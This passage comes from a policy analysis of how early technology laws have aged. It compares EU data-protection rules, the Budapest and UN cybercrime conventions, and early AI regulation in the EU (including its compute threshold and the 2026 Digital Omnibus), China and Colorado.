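Germany and France had warned that the Commission's plan could harm the European economy. Their position is easier to understand given that publishers and advertisers earn money when visitors click "accept", and banners let them ask again on every site. Businesses that once complained about the consent rule therefore had reason to prefer it to a change that made refusing easier. Dickinson and Frazier's claim that statutes develop their own constituencies fits this case better than any other so far, although the advertising industry would probably have fought a browser setting whenever it was proposed.

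Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' compromise. German officials had wanted the effects assessed first, and thought three months was long enough before a website could ask again. Rudl also writes that the member states left the definition of personal data unchanged only on the surface, since the new rules on coded data are meant to make AI training easier.

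None of this is law yet, and the GDPR and the consent rule for cookies stay as they are until the two legislators agree. Their talks can start only when Parliament has its own position, which Rudl said was due in February 2027. Members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The privacy advocacy group noyb classed 248 of the amendments from the European People's Party, the largest group in Parliament, as weakening privacy. In early December 2026, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's negotiations had paused because that party was divided.

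Companies that favour simplification are also frustrated. An executive at the chemicals company INEOS complained that the EU was "hardwired" to create rules but poor at removing them (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). The cookie rule supports the complaint. But the EU amended the AI Act within eight months of a proposal, so its procedures allow quick changes when governments and Parliament agree.

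### First mover or large market?

The EU's data rules had both an early start and a large market, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed to their spread. Sweden partly separates the two, because it legislated 22 years before the EU's directive but had only about eight million people, and few countries adopted its licences. European rules spread much further once the EU could cut off the flow of data from a market of hundreds of millions of people. That favours Bradford's view that market size and strictness matter more than being first. But the directive's content came largely from the convention and from national laws that early movers had written, so early movers still shaped the rules that spread.

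Trade figures could help show why countries copy EU data protection law. If they copy it for access to the European market, countries that sell many data services to the EU should have passed laws earlier and matched the EU's text more closely than similar countries that sell few. If they copy it because the text is a convenient model, trade should make little difference.

Another test is whether countries copy GDPR provisions that bring no trading advantage. New Zealand has an EU adequacy decision even though its law gives people no right to move their data between companies, so other governments have little commercial reason to copy that right. Nigeria, which has no adequacy decision, included it in its 2023 law anyway. This suggests its legislators used the GDPR as a model and were not only seeking market access. Comparing many such provisions across many countries would show how common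 this is.

The pending amendments could provide the best test, because they would change the EU's rules without changing the size of its market. If the EU loosens the GDPR and other countries soon loosen their own laws, they were probably responding to the EU's current demands. If they keep the stricter text for years, the original wording has influence apart from those demands. Researchers would then need to ask whether those governments kept the text because they preferred it or because they lacked the votes to change it.

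## Do early rules spread? The Budapest Convention on cybercrime

The EU could press other countries to copy its data rules because it controlled access to a rich market. The Council of Europe controls no market, yet it reports that 164 countries have drawn on its Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention, in writing their own laws. Governments began signing the treaty in November 2001, before smartphones and cloud storage, when many countries' laws did not yet mention computers. But it came late relative to the harm, since the United States had passed its hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 15 years earlier.

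### What the treaty does

A country that joins has to do three things:

- Make certain acts crimes, including breaking into computers, damaging data, computer fraud and distributing child sexual abuse material.
- Give its police specific powers over electronic evidence. They must be able to make a company preserve data at once or hand it over, to search computers, and to intercept messages in transit.
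- Help other members' police, partly through contact points that answer at any hour.

Suppose that police in Ghana trace an online fraud to a mail server in Portugal. The provider may delete its logs within weeks, long before a formal request for legal help goes through. Ghana's contact point asks Portugal's to have the logs preserved, which Portuguese law lets the police order. Ghana then sends a formal request for the logs themselves. Portugal can't refuse on the ground that the conduct is legal there, since both countries treat computer fraud as a crime.

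The convention's police powers apply to electronic evidence of any crime, such as a murder suspect's messages. Article 15 requires each country to limit these powers through its own law, with "adequate protection of human rights and liberties" and, where appropriate, supervision by a judge or other independent body.

Any country may apply to join, but it must first have a suitable law, or at least a draft, and the existing members must agree. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of 2 June 2026, including the United States, Japan, Brazil and Nigeria. Ireland and South Africa have signed without ratifying, and 13 more countries have been invited to join.

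### Counting the borrowers

The Council of Europe's Cybercrime Programme Office helps governments write cybercrime laws and also counts them. *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013* (Council of Europe, 2026) covers all 193 UN member states. Each cell of the table gives the number of states in January 2013, then in December 2025.

| Region (states) | Took part in the Council's cybercrime activities | Used the treaty as a guide or source | Offences largely in place | Police powers largely in place |
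|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa (54) | 20 → 53 | 21 → 44 | 6 → 34 | 5 → 27 |
| Americas (35) | 24 → 35 | 22 → 28 | 10 → 24 | 5 → 19 |
| Asia (42) | 25 → 36 | 25 → 31 | 13 → 21 | 8 → 12 |
| Europe (48) | 47 → 48 | 46 → 47 | 38 → 46 | 31 → 37 |
| Oceania (14) | 12 → 14 | 10 → 14 | 3 → 9 | 1 → 9 |
| All (193) | 128 → 186 | 124 → 164 | 70 → 134 | 50 → 104 |

Supporters usually quote the figure of 164, which is the weakest. A state qualifies if the structure or concepts of "at least some provisions" of its law reflect the treaty. The office also has an interest in the result, because donors pay for its training and a rising count suggests that the training works. It calls the overview "cursory" and writes that states "seem" to have the offences in place.

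Still, the office also revises its numbers downwards. Its count of Asian states with the police powers fell from 13 in 2018 to 11 in 2020, and its count for Europe fell from 39 in 2020 to 37 in 2025. The office notes that these powers are hard to identify without a closer study of each country.

The gap between the last two columns is more informative than the headline. A legislature can easily copy a list of crimes, but the powers are useful only to a country with trained police and judges. The office reports that some governments hold back from adopting them for that reason. It adds that many countries start reforms without finishing them, so drafts are delayed for years or disappear, and that some pass a law but not the regulations needed to apply it. By the stricter measure, 104 countries, or 54% of the total, had most of the treaty's police powers by the end of 2025, far fewer than 164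 but more than the number of countries that have joined.

### Why the text has lasted

The Council of Europe attributes the treaty's long life partly to its technology-neutral wording. Ransomware was rare when the treaty was signed in 2001, but a gang that breaks into a hospital's computers and encrypts its files commits two of the treaty's original offences, illegal access and data interference.

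General wording does not guarantee a good law, however. The "exceeds authorized access" clause of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act could be read to cover almost any misconduct on a computer until the Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren* in 2021. The broad reading let prosecutors bring charges that carried up to ten years in prison. Companies could use it too, because, as Dickinson notes, the 1996 amendment also let private parties sue under the act. In rejecting that reading, the Court observed that it would make it a crime to use a false name on Facebook.

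The Budapest Convention has a similar gap. It requires countries to punish access "without right" and leaves them to decide what that means. A country may, but need not, limit the offence to people who get past security measures or act dishonestly. The United States ratified the treaty in 2006, while its own courts still disagreed about how to treat employees who misused their passwords. The treaty's wording has lasted partly because it left the hardest question to each member. One advantage over the American statute was that a bad court ruling in one country did not bind the other members.

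#### Guidance notes and protocols

The treaty's members have also kept it current through a committee that meets regularly. In December 2012 the committee decided to issue guidance notes, which record the members' common understanding of how the articles apply "in the light of legal, policy and technological developments", according to the Council of Europe's *Guidance Notes*. By November 2025 it had adopted 14. The first explained that "computer system" includes devices such as smartphones, and later notes covered botnets (networks of hijacked computers), malware, spam and election interference. The note on ransomware sets out how countries can use existing articles to prosecute and investigate attacks, according to Digital Watch's *New guidance note by Council of Europe’s Cybercrime Convention Committee*. None of the 14 is about when access is "without right".

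A guidance note needs no ratification, but a protocol, which adds new text to the treaty, binds only the countries that ratify it. Protocols have therefore been much slower. One on racist and xenophobic material opened for signature in 2003, and by June 2026 only 38 of the 82 parties had joined. Another, which opened in May 2022, would speed up access to electronic evidence by letting police in one member country ask for some data directly from a company in another. Four years later, 52 countries had signed it but only four had ratified it, one short of the five needed for it to take effect. Amending an early treaty is thus about as hard as critics of early law would expect, and the Budapest Convention has avoided the problem mostly because it hasn't needed new text.

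This upkeep also costs money, and the committee's meetings depend on voluntary contributions. The Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026) warned that current project funding would run out by January 2027. At the same plenary, the committee extended the mandate of a working group studying how the treaty applies to crimes involving AI.

### Being first, or being taught?

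The Council of Europe's training had reached 186 countries by the end of 2025, so almost every government that borrowed from the treaty had also had some contact with its promoters. That makes it hard to attribute the treaty's spread to its being first.

Kiribati, a Pacific island state, shows how the training works. The Council of Europe reports that Kiribati began its reform in December 2020, with the Council's experts reviewing drafts and running workshops. Kiribati passed a law in July 2022, was invited to join the treaty in June 2023 and became a member a year later. The Council says it has helped more than 50 countries align their laws with the treaty. A country needs at least a draft law before it can join, which gives governments a reason to finish their reforms.

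The regional figures fit the view that training mattered. The number of African states lacking most of the offences fell from 48 in 2013 to 20 in 2025, while the number taking part in the Council's activities rose from 20 to 53. In Asia, where participation rose only from 25 states to 36, the number lacking most of the offences fell from 29 to 21.

But a government that already planned a cybercrime law had good reason to ask for help, and one that disliked the treaty had reason to stay away, so a government's attitude could explain both whether it took part in training and whether it passed a law. "Taking part" is also a weak measure, since it may mean sending one official to one conference. In Oceania, 12 of the 14 states had already taken part by 2013, when only three had most of the offences.

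By January 2013, before most of the African training, 124 states were already using the treaty as a guide, and 128 had taken part in the Council's activities. The regional totals for participation and borrowing were nearly identical, which suggests that the two went together from the start. The early borrowing may therefore not be an effect of being first.

The Budapest Convention's head start probably mattered most because it made the convention the text that trainers taught. Until the UN adopted its own convention in December 2024, no rival treaty was open to countries everywhere, so a government that wanted foreign help with a cybercrime law usually got help based on the Budapest text. Each new party then made joining more attractive, because it added another police force that had promised to cooperate. The number of countries that had joined, signed or received an invitation rose from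 74 in early 2020 to 97 at the end of 2025, a period in which governments also negotiated the UN alternative.

Governments copied the Budapest text because it came with free legal advice, police training and a promise of help from abroad. Companies played no part in this, unlike in the de facto Brussels Effect.

### What critics object to

Critics mostly complain that the treaty defines police powers precisely but is vague about protecting people from them. Every member must be able to intercept messages, but Article 15 leaves the details of supervision to national law. Digital Watch's *Comparative analysis* reports criticism that the treaty and its protocols lack specific procedural protections for privacy and free expression. A government with weak courts can adopt the powers and do little to enforce the safeguards. The Council of Europe's overview tracks the offences and powers but not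 the safeguards, so how far the treaty's protections have spread is unknown.

The gap around "without right" also worries security researchers, who look for weaknesses in other people's systems so the owners can fix them. If national law does not require dishonest intent, a researcher who probes a system without permission commits the same offence as a thief. The treaty protects people who possess hacking tools for authorised testing, but this does not cover unauthorised testing. Members can improve on the treaty's minimum standard, so a country that punishes honest researchers has made that choice itself. But a country that copies the treaty quickly, with borrowed experts and little debate, is more likely to copy only the minimum.

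Other governments objected to the treaty as a whole. Russia helped to prepare it but was the only member of the Council of Europe that never signed. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that Russian representatives thought one article infringed their country's sovereignty, and that Alexander Seger, a former secretary of the treaty's committee, considers this a misreading. The disputed article lets police obtain data stored in another country with the consent of someone who has lawful authority over it. India has also stayed out, and its officials have objected that it had no part in the drafting. This is a drawback of moving first, since countries absent from the drafting have less reason to accept the result. China and Indonesia are outside the treaty too. Only 8 of Asia's 42 states had joined, signed or been invited to join by the end of 2025.

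### The rival that borrowed from it

Russia proposed a replacement for the Budapest Convention, presenting a draft at a security conference in St Petersburg in 2016 and taking a version to the UN the next year. In 2019 the General Assembly voted to begin work on a treaty. According to Meduza, Russia wanted it to cover offences such as "extremism" and "discrediting the authorities". The treaty that the General Assembly adopted on 24 December 2024 mainly covers hacking, fraud and sexual offences against children.

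The UN treaty borrows a good deal from the Budapest Convention. Digital Watch found that it largely replicates the older definitions and that the core police powers are similar. The SIRIUS Project's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* explains that it also sorts electronic data into the same three categories, which cover who a subscriber is, where messages went, and what they contained. This is stronger evidence of influence than the count of 164 countries, because the government that started the UN process wanted to replace the Budapest Convention.

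The two treaties differ in several ways:

| | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | Include copyright infringement | Leave out copyright; add money laundering, grooming of children and sharing intimate images without consent |
| Cooperation on evidence | For any crime | Mainly for crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Safeguards | Set by national law, with named human rights treaties as a reference | Set by national law, in line with international human rights obligations; add a right to an effective remedy |

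The UN negotiators thus left safeguards to national law, the feature of the Budapest Convention that its critics disliked most. An expert interviewed in CIVICUS Lens' *The global reach of the UN Convention against Cybercrime* argued that the UN treaty has only the minimum human rights standards that Budapest members needed in order to sign. If so, the Budapest Convention's influence secured those standards but gave the negotiators little reason to exceed them.

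The UN convention opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. Ian Tennant, writing for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, reported that 72 countries signed there, more than expected, but that the big technology companies stayed away. The United Nations' official status page, *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*, listed 79 signatories and three parties in July 2026. By 4 December there were 96 signatories, according to Propp (2026) in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. They include India, which signed in September, and 44 of the Budapest Convention's 82 parties, but not the United States.

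Signing commits a government to little, and the UN convention takes effect only after 40 countries have ratified it. The Dutch government's treaty register, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (Overheid.nl), lists Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam as the three that have. Qatar refused to be bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images because it considered them contrary to Islamic law and its national values. Azerbaijan used an option carried over from the Budapest Convention to limit the offence of illegal access to people who get past security measures with dishonest intent, which is the limit security researchers want.

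#### The dispute over a further protocol

Governments are already arguing about additions to the UN convention. The General Assembly told the committee that drafted it to negotiate a protocol with further offences, and the committee is due to meet in January 2027. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) compares the proposals. China wants offences covering online gambling, terrorism and the deliberate use of AI to spread false information. It would also make advertising, payment and technical firms liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's list is longer and includes extremism, public disorder, certain statements about history, and a general clause covering any other intentional unlawful act that causes substantial harm through computers.

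The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint. Britain proposes asking first whether the convention is insufficient, then whether other treaties leave a real gap. Norway opposes new offences where using a computer does not change the nature, scale or impact of the crime. Anjum and Abdalla make the same point about AI. Because the convention names acts instead of techniques, it can already cover fraud committed with AI, and a separate AI offence would be justified only if it filled a gap.

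Russia and China could answer that the UN convention's drafters, like Budapest's, left out harms that many governments care about, and that later protocols are the normal way to add them. But the Budapest members wrote their protocol on electronic evidence only after their treaty had been in use for years, while the UN committee will discuss additions to a convention that no police force has yet been able to use.

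## Have early AI laws aged well?

The Budapest Convention has needed little new text because it names acts that criminals were already committing, such as breaking into computers. Drafters of AI laws had to predict which products and companies would need oversight several years later. The EU, China and Colorado all changed their rules within about two years of adopting them, mostly by covering harms they had left out, dropping burdensome duties or moving dates. The EU has kept its two most debatable choices, which are to sort most AI by use and to identify the most powerful models by how much computation went into training them.

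### From products to models

The Commission's draft of April 2021 followed the EU's approach to products such as toys and lifts, which starts from what a product is for. It sorted AI into four groups:

- **Banned uses**, such as governments scoring citizens on their behaviour.
- **High-risk uses** in eight areas, including hiring, education and border control. Providers would have to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight.
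- **Systems such as chatbots**, whose providers only had to make clear that users were dealing with a machine.
- **Everything else**, which carried no new duties.

The draft was designed to address organisations that buy a program for one purpose and then make biased or faulty decisions about people with it. This reflected the harms seen by 2021 reasonably well, but it fits badly with a general-purpose model, which can both rank job applicants and help write malware. The draft had no chapter on such models, so its strict duties would have applied to a general chatbot only if somebody supplied it for a listed use.

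Officials noticed the gap before ChatGPT made it obvious. The member states spent much of 2022 working on a common position that would have extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. They adopted it on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT appeared. Parliament's position of June 2023 added separate duties for the underlying models. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead, but negotiators kept binding rules in the deal they reached in December.

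The Act therefore has two layers of rules for general-purpose models. All developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The EU thus filled the largest gap in its threat model before the law took effect, and both sides of the debate can cite this. The long negotiation helped, because a draft passed within a year would have had no chapter on the models that mattered most. But having an open draft also let legislators add the new rules at once, while a government that began work in 2023 had to start from nothing.

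### Where agents fit

AI agents carry out a series of actions on their own, such as reading mail, using software and running code. The European Union's amending law of July 2026 mentions them once, in a list of codes that testing bodies use to declare which kinds of AI they can assess. The list puts "agentic AI" under emerging technologies that no other code covers. This entry gives agents' makers no new duties. The Commission can update the list by delegated act.

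Whether the high-risk rules apply to an agent depends on the intended purpose its maker describes. Suppose a company sells a general office assistant, and a recruiter tells it to shortlist candidates. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the recruiter has changed the assistant's purpose and may take on a provider's legal duties, including risk management and technical documentation. The amending law requires the original maker to help by handing over documents, describing known failures and giving technical access, unless the maker has clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system.

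This arrangement makes sense when a customer deliberately adapts a product. It works less well when an AI agent moves between tasks by itself. A manager who asks an agent to handle an inbox may not notice that some of the messages are job applications. Few managers could write a provider's documentation for a system they did not build.

The Commission's AI Office supervises most agents whose maker also developed the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most agents built on another company's model. Two agents that do the same work can therefore have different supervisors.

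The chapter on general-purpose models suits agents better because its duties do not depend on a stated use. The Act's preamble lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the possible systemic risks. But the Act mostly exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, so agents that do research inside a laboratory largely fall outside it. Amodei's proposed American law would cover models that companies use only internally.

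Legislators found a better way to deal with general-purpose tools when they wrote the ban on sexual deepfakes. It covers systems built to make such images, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A maker therefore cannot escape the ban by describing its image generator as an art tool. If legislators applied the same test to hiring or credit, the maker of an AI agent would have to consider how customers were likely to use it, though the maker would also have to guard against a far wider range of uses.

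### A line at 10²⁵ operations

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The count includes operations used to generate artificial training data and to fine-tune the model. A developer that exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission and may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the model's autonomy, the tools it can operate and its number of business users.

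The legislators chose computation because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate it falls nearly threefold each year, with a plausible range from slightly under twofold to slightly over fivefold.

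Suppose that a certain ability took 10²⁵ operations in 2023. The table shows how many it would take in later years.

| Year | Twofold fall a year | Threefold fall a year | Fivefold fall a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| 2025 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²³ |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 8 × 10²² |

At the middle rate, a developer in 2026 could reproduce the ability with about 4 × 10²³ operations, one twenty-seventh of the original amount and far below the threshold. The developer would not automatically have to test for dangerous abilities. It would still have to provide the basic documentation, because the Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally treat models above 10²³ operations as general-purpose.

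Meanwhile, more developers can afford to train models above the threshold. Very few models exceeded 10²⁵ operations when negotiators agreed on that figure in December 2023. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, put the number at more than 30 in 2026, and the true number may be higher because many developers do not publish how much computation they used.

Whether the threshold should now rise or fall depends on whether it is meant to identify the most advanced models or to catch a particular danger, and no single number can do both. The Act defines the abilities that create systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models. On that definition the threshold should rise, since a model just above it is no longer near the frontier, but raising it would eventually exempt models that are still as dangerous as when it covered them. If the purpose is to catch a particular danger, such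 as help with making weapons, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less compute to develop, though it would then cover a growing number of ordinary models.

#### Computation after training

As Leicht noted, developers can also get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question. Suppose one developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations and another trains one with 3 × 10²⁵. If the smaller model uses a hundred times as much computation on a hard problem, it may match the larger one's quick answer. Only the larger model crosses the legal threshold, which doesn't count the computation customers use to run a model.

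The extra cost limits how often people will do this, so the threshold is still some guide to what a model can do cheaply for millions of users. It is a much weaker guide to what the model could do for one determined attacker with a single valuable question. An attacker could also run many copies at once.

Raposo also objects that only a few leading developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses the threshold. Developers who train on that scale pay for the computation and so have reason to track it, which weakens the objection. It is stronger for a company that adapts somebody else's model, because the company may not know how much computation the original took.

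#### The power to change it

The Commission may amend the threshold by delegated act and add other measures, such as test results. The amending law keeps this power in place until August 2029 and renews it automatically unless Parliament or the member states object. Either can also block a particular change within three months, or within six if one of them asks for more time. The Commission could therefore change the threshold faster than the European Union could pass a new law, but Raposo still described the threshold as 10²⁵ in September 2026.

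*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* called thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advised lawmakers to provide for replacing the measure as well as updating the value. American officials repeatedly raised the MTOPS limit on computer exports but neglected to provide for replacing MTOPS itself. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can use its delegated power to set other indicators alongside computation, but removing computation altogether would probably take new legislation.

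The threshold is ageing, but it does not yet meet the test for lock-in. Legislators expected it to need updating and gave the Commission the power to change it. In the meantime, the Commission can apply the rules to a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Lock-in would require the Commission to acknowledge that the threshold no longer works and then fail to change it.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

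The Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to begin. It moved several dates:

| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National test programmes in which companies try out AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
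| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The last of these was a compromise in which legislators shortened the Commission's proposed six-month grace period for content marking, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

Legislators also changed some of the content. Besides the ban on sexual deepfakes, they banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, and both bans began to apply on 2 December 2026. They narrowed the definition of a "safety component" so that software which only makes a machine more convenient or efficient is not classed as high-risk. They let more companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. Finally, they softened the duty of AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure that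 their staff understood the AI they use well enough, and now have to take measures that support this understanding.

Much of the Act stayed on schedule. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against reading the Omnibus as a broad pause. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the general transparency duties still began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models the same day, and Tech Jacks Solutions reports that legislators did not postpone those powers. The original bans, the eight high-risk areas and the compute threshold also stayed in place.

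#### Criticism from both sides

Raposo considers the changes mostly cosmetic and traces the Act's problems to its design. The technical standards are supposed to work across fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that suits one may mean little in another. Few testing bodies can assess a product under all the EU laws that apply to it. Companies that join the supervised test programmes avoid fines if they act in good faith, but they remain liable for any harm they cause and get little in return for inviting regulators in. She writes that the Omnibus gives everyone "more time to remain uncertain", and thinks this uncertainty favours companies with plenty of lawyers.

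She makes an exception for the ban on sexual deepfakes, which she praises as a specific answer to a demonstrable problem. Campaigners agree that the harm is serious but object to how legislators handled it. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* points out that the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its bans. AlgorithmWatch's joint analysis with other rights groups argues that the same deal delayed safeguards, weakened transparency and opened new loopholes.

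The postponement will have one lasting effect of this kind. A company that first sells a hiring program in November 2027 can keep selling that version after the duties begin, with no further requirements, until it significantly changes the design. Under the original dates, only programs first sold before August 2026 had this exemption. The sixteen-month postponement extends it to systems first sold during that period, though providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Many systems will lose the exemption in time because companies update most software often, but a company that wants to keep it has a reason not to improve its product.

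In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli criticised the Commission for putting the postponement into a larger package. She thought it could have passed a separate law that changed only the dates, perhaps within a couple of months. The larger package risked letting the original rules take effect for a few months before legislators finished. They finished less than a week before the rules would have taken effect.

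#### The defence

A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that legislators replaced the Commission's readiness trigger with fixed dates. They kept the Commission's reasoning that companies needed standards and guidance first. In the preamble, legislators claimed to ease compliance "without reducing the level of protection". The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) also describes the changes as supporting companies while keeping the main provisions and the risk-based approach.

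The defence is strongest on the cause of the delay. Caroli considered the national governments' lateness a larger factor than the missing standards. If so, the fault lay partly in how officials carried out the law. But the Act's drafters had also set a fixed date for duties that depended on other people's work, without providing for that work being late. The new law also sets a fixed date and leaves that dependence in place. It provides only that the Commission should have the supporting measures ready in time.

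Politics also played a part. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, Philip Haynes, an emeritus professor of public policy, says the EU shifted its priorities towards removing barriers that businesses complained about. Big technology companies lobbied for more time, and Friedrich Merz, Germany's chancellor, argued that too much regulation was holding back industrial AI. Jean Monnet Saar, a European law website, criticises the Commission for answering complaints one at a time without a wider plan, and argues that European companies are hindered more by a lack of investment and infrastructure than by regulation.

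The Omnibus therefore corrects some parts of the law but only delays the largest, the duties for high-risk systems. The deepfake ban covers a harm that the original drafters had addressed mainly through labelling, and the narrower definition of a safety component and the softer literacy duty remove burdens that legislators acknowledged. For high-risk systems, legislators corrected a timetable that nobody could have met properly, but they did not settle whether the duties themselves are workable. The first clear test comes on 2 December 2027, and the delay will have served its purpose if companies have usable standards by then. Another postponement would make Raposo's account much more convincing than the legislators' own.

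### China's rules of November 2022

China legislated earlier on this kind of AI, and its rules came closest to being overtaken immediately. Neuillé (2025) recounts in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation* that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued rules on 25 November 2022 for "deep synthesis", its term for technology that generates or alters content. Providers had to disclose and label synthetic content. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later.

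The regulator adopted a second set of rules in May 2023, the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August. These used the term "generative AI", which the rest of the world had settled on. Neuillé treats the episode as a striking example of rapid obsolescence, because the first rules were too basic for a technology that millions of people suddenly used, and their terminology was outdated.

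The criticism is fair about the name but too harsh about the rules. The definition of deep synthesis included programs that generate text and hold question-and-answer conversations, so it would have covered a service like ChatGPT, which the drafters had not seen. They did underestimate how much people would use such a service. The regulator kept the rules, added duties on matters such as training data, and built on them in its labelling rules of September 2025.

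China repaired its rules less than nine months after ChatGPT's release, whereas the EU needed just over twelve months to agree on its chapter and another eight to bring the Act into force. One agency wrote both sets of Chinese rules and did not need a parliament's vote. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was in a similar position with its gene-splicing guidelines, except that it had to vote on changes in open meetings. China's regulator also wanted to keep political control over what people read, and the measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". A fast procedure lets a regulator extend that control as easily as it can correct a mistake.

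### What became of Colorado's act

Colorado took two years to repair its AI law, although the governor named the problem on the day he signed it. The act aimed to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI that was a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024. In his letter to legislators, which Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* quotes, he objected to a "complex compliance regime" and urged them to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that some technology companies and industry groups had urged him to reject the bill.

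Colorado's 2024 AI law was due to take effect in February 2026. According to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, lawmakers began working on revisions as soon as the governor signed it. The legislature also convened several task forces. After attempts to revise the law failed in spring 2025, legislators met in a special session that August and agreed only to delay the start to 30 June 2026, a date that Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* confirms.

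The rest happened within three weeks in 2026:

- **24 April:** The US Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the act. LawFuel, a legal news site, calls this the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law. The department argued that the act's provisions on diversity violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.
- **27 April:** A magistrate judge paused enforcement. The parties had asked for this jointly, so the judge had not ruled on whether the act was constitutional.
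- **1 May:** Legislators introduced a replacement. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6.
- **14 May:** Polis signed it, and the 2024 act disappeared without ever having taken effect.

Colorado's 2024 act would have required a company that used AI to choose employees to assess the system's impact and run a risk-management programme, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Under the replacement law, from 1 January 2027, the company must instead tell applicants that it uses the technology. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played. The applicant can correct wrong personal data and ask for a human to reconsider.

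The new duties cost less to meet and are easier to understand, but they are weaker against discrimination that shows up only across many decisions. A rejected applicant sees only one decision and cannot know that the system turns down women more often than men. The state's existing discrimination law still applies. Vivek (2026), in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, explains that developers and the companies using their systems will share liability according to fault, and that a developer is not liable if a customer uses its system in a way the developer never intended. Under the original law, each could have been liable for the full amount.

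Whether these changes repaired a flaw depends on which complaint one accepts. Polis objected to the burden, and the legislature removed much of it, but nobody responsible for the law denied that algorithmic discrimination was a real danger. The near-unanimous votes do not show that legislators agreed freely, since they faced a start date less than two months away, a lawsuit and a hostile federal government. As with the American encryption limits, pressure from a court case helped bring about a change that years of argument had not.

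The new law repeats one of the EU's mistakes on a smaller scale. The state's attorney general has until 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin, to write the rules clarifying the explanations owed to rejected applicants, so companies may have no time to prepare. Legislators softened the effect by giving companies, until 2030, 60 days to correct most violations before the attorney general can sue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's pending challenge could delay the start date.

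### When each flaw was found and fixed

For each rule, the table gives the date by which the people responsible had acknowledged the problem and the date they changed the rule.

| Law | Flaw | Recognised | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2021 draft | No rules for general-purpose models | December 2022 | Deal of December 2023, in force August 2024 |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties due before standards and supervisors were ready | November 2025 | July 2026, by postponement |
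| EU AI Act | No ban on tools for sexual deepfakes | By May 2026 | July 2026, applying from December 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Compute threshold expected to go out of date | 2024, in the Act itself | Still 10²⁵ in September 2026 |
| China's deep-synthesis rules | Too few duties for widely used generative AI | By May 2023 | August 2023, by additional rules |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Heavy compliance burden | May 2024 | Delayed in August 2025, replaced in May 2026 |

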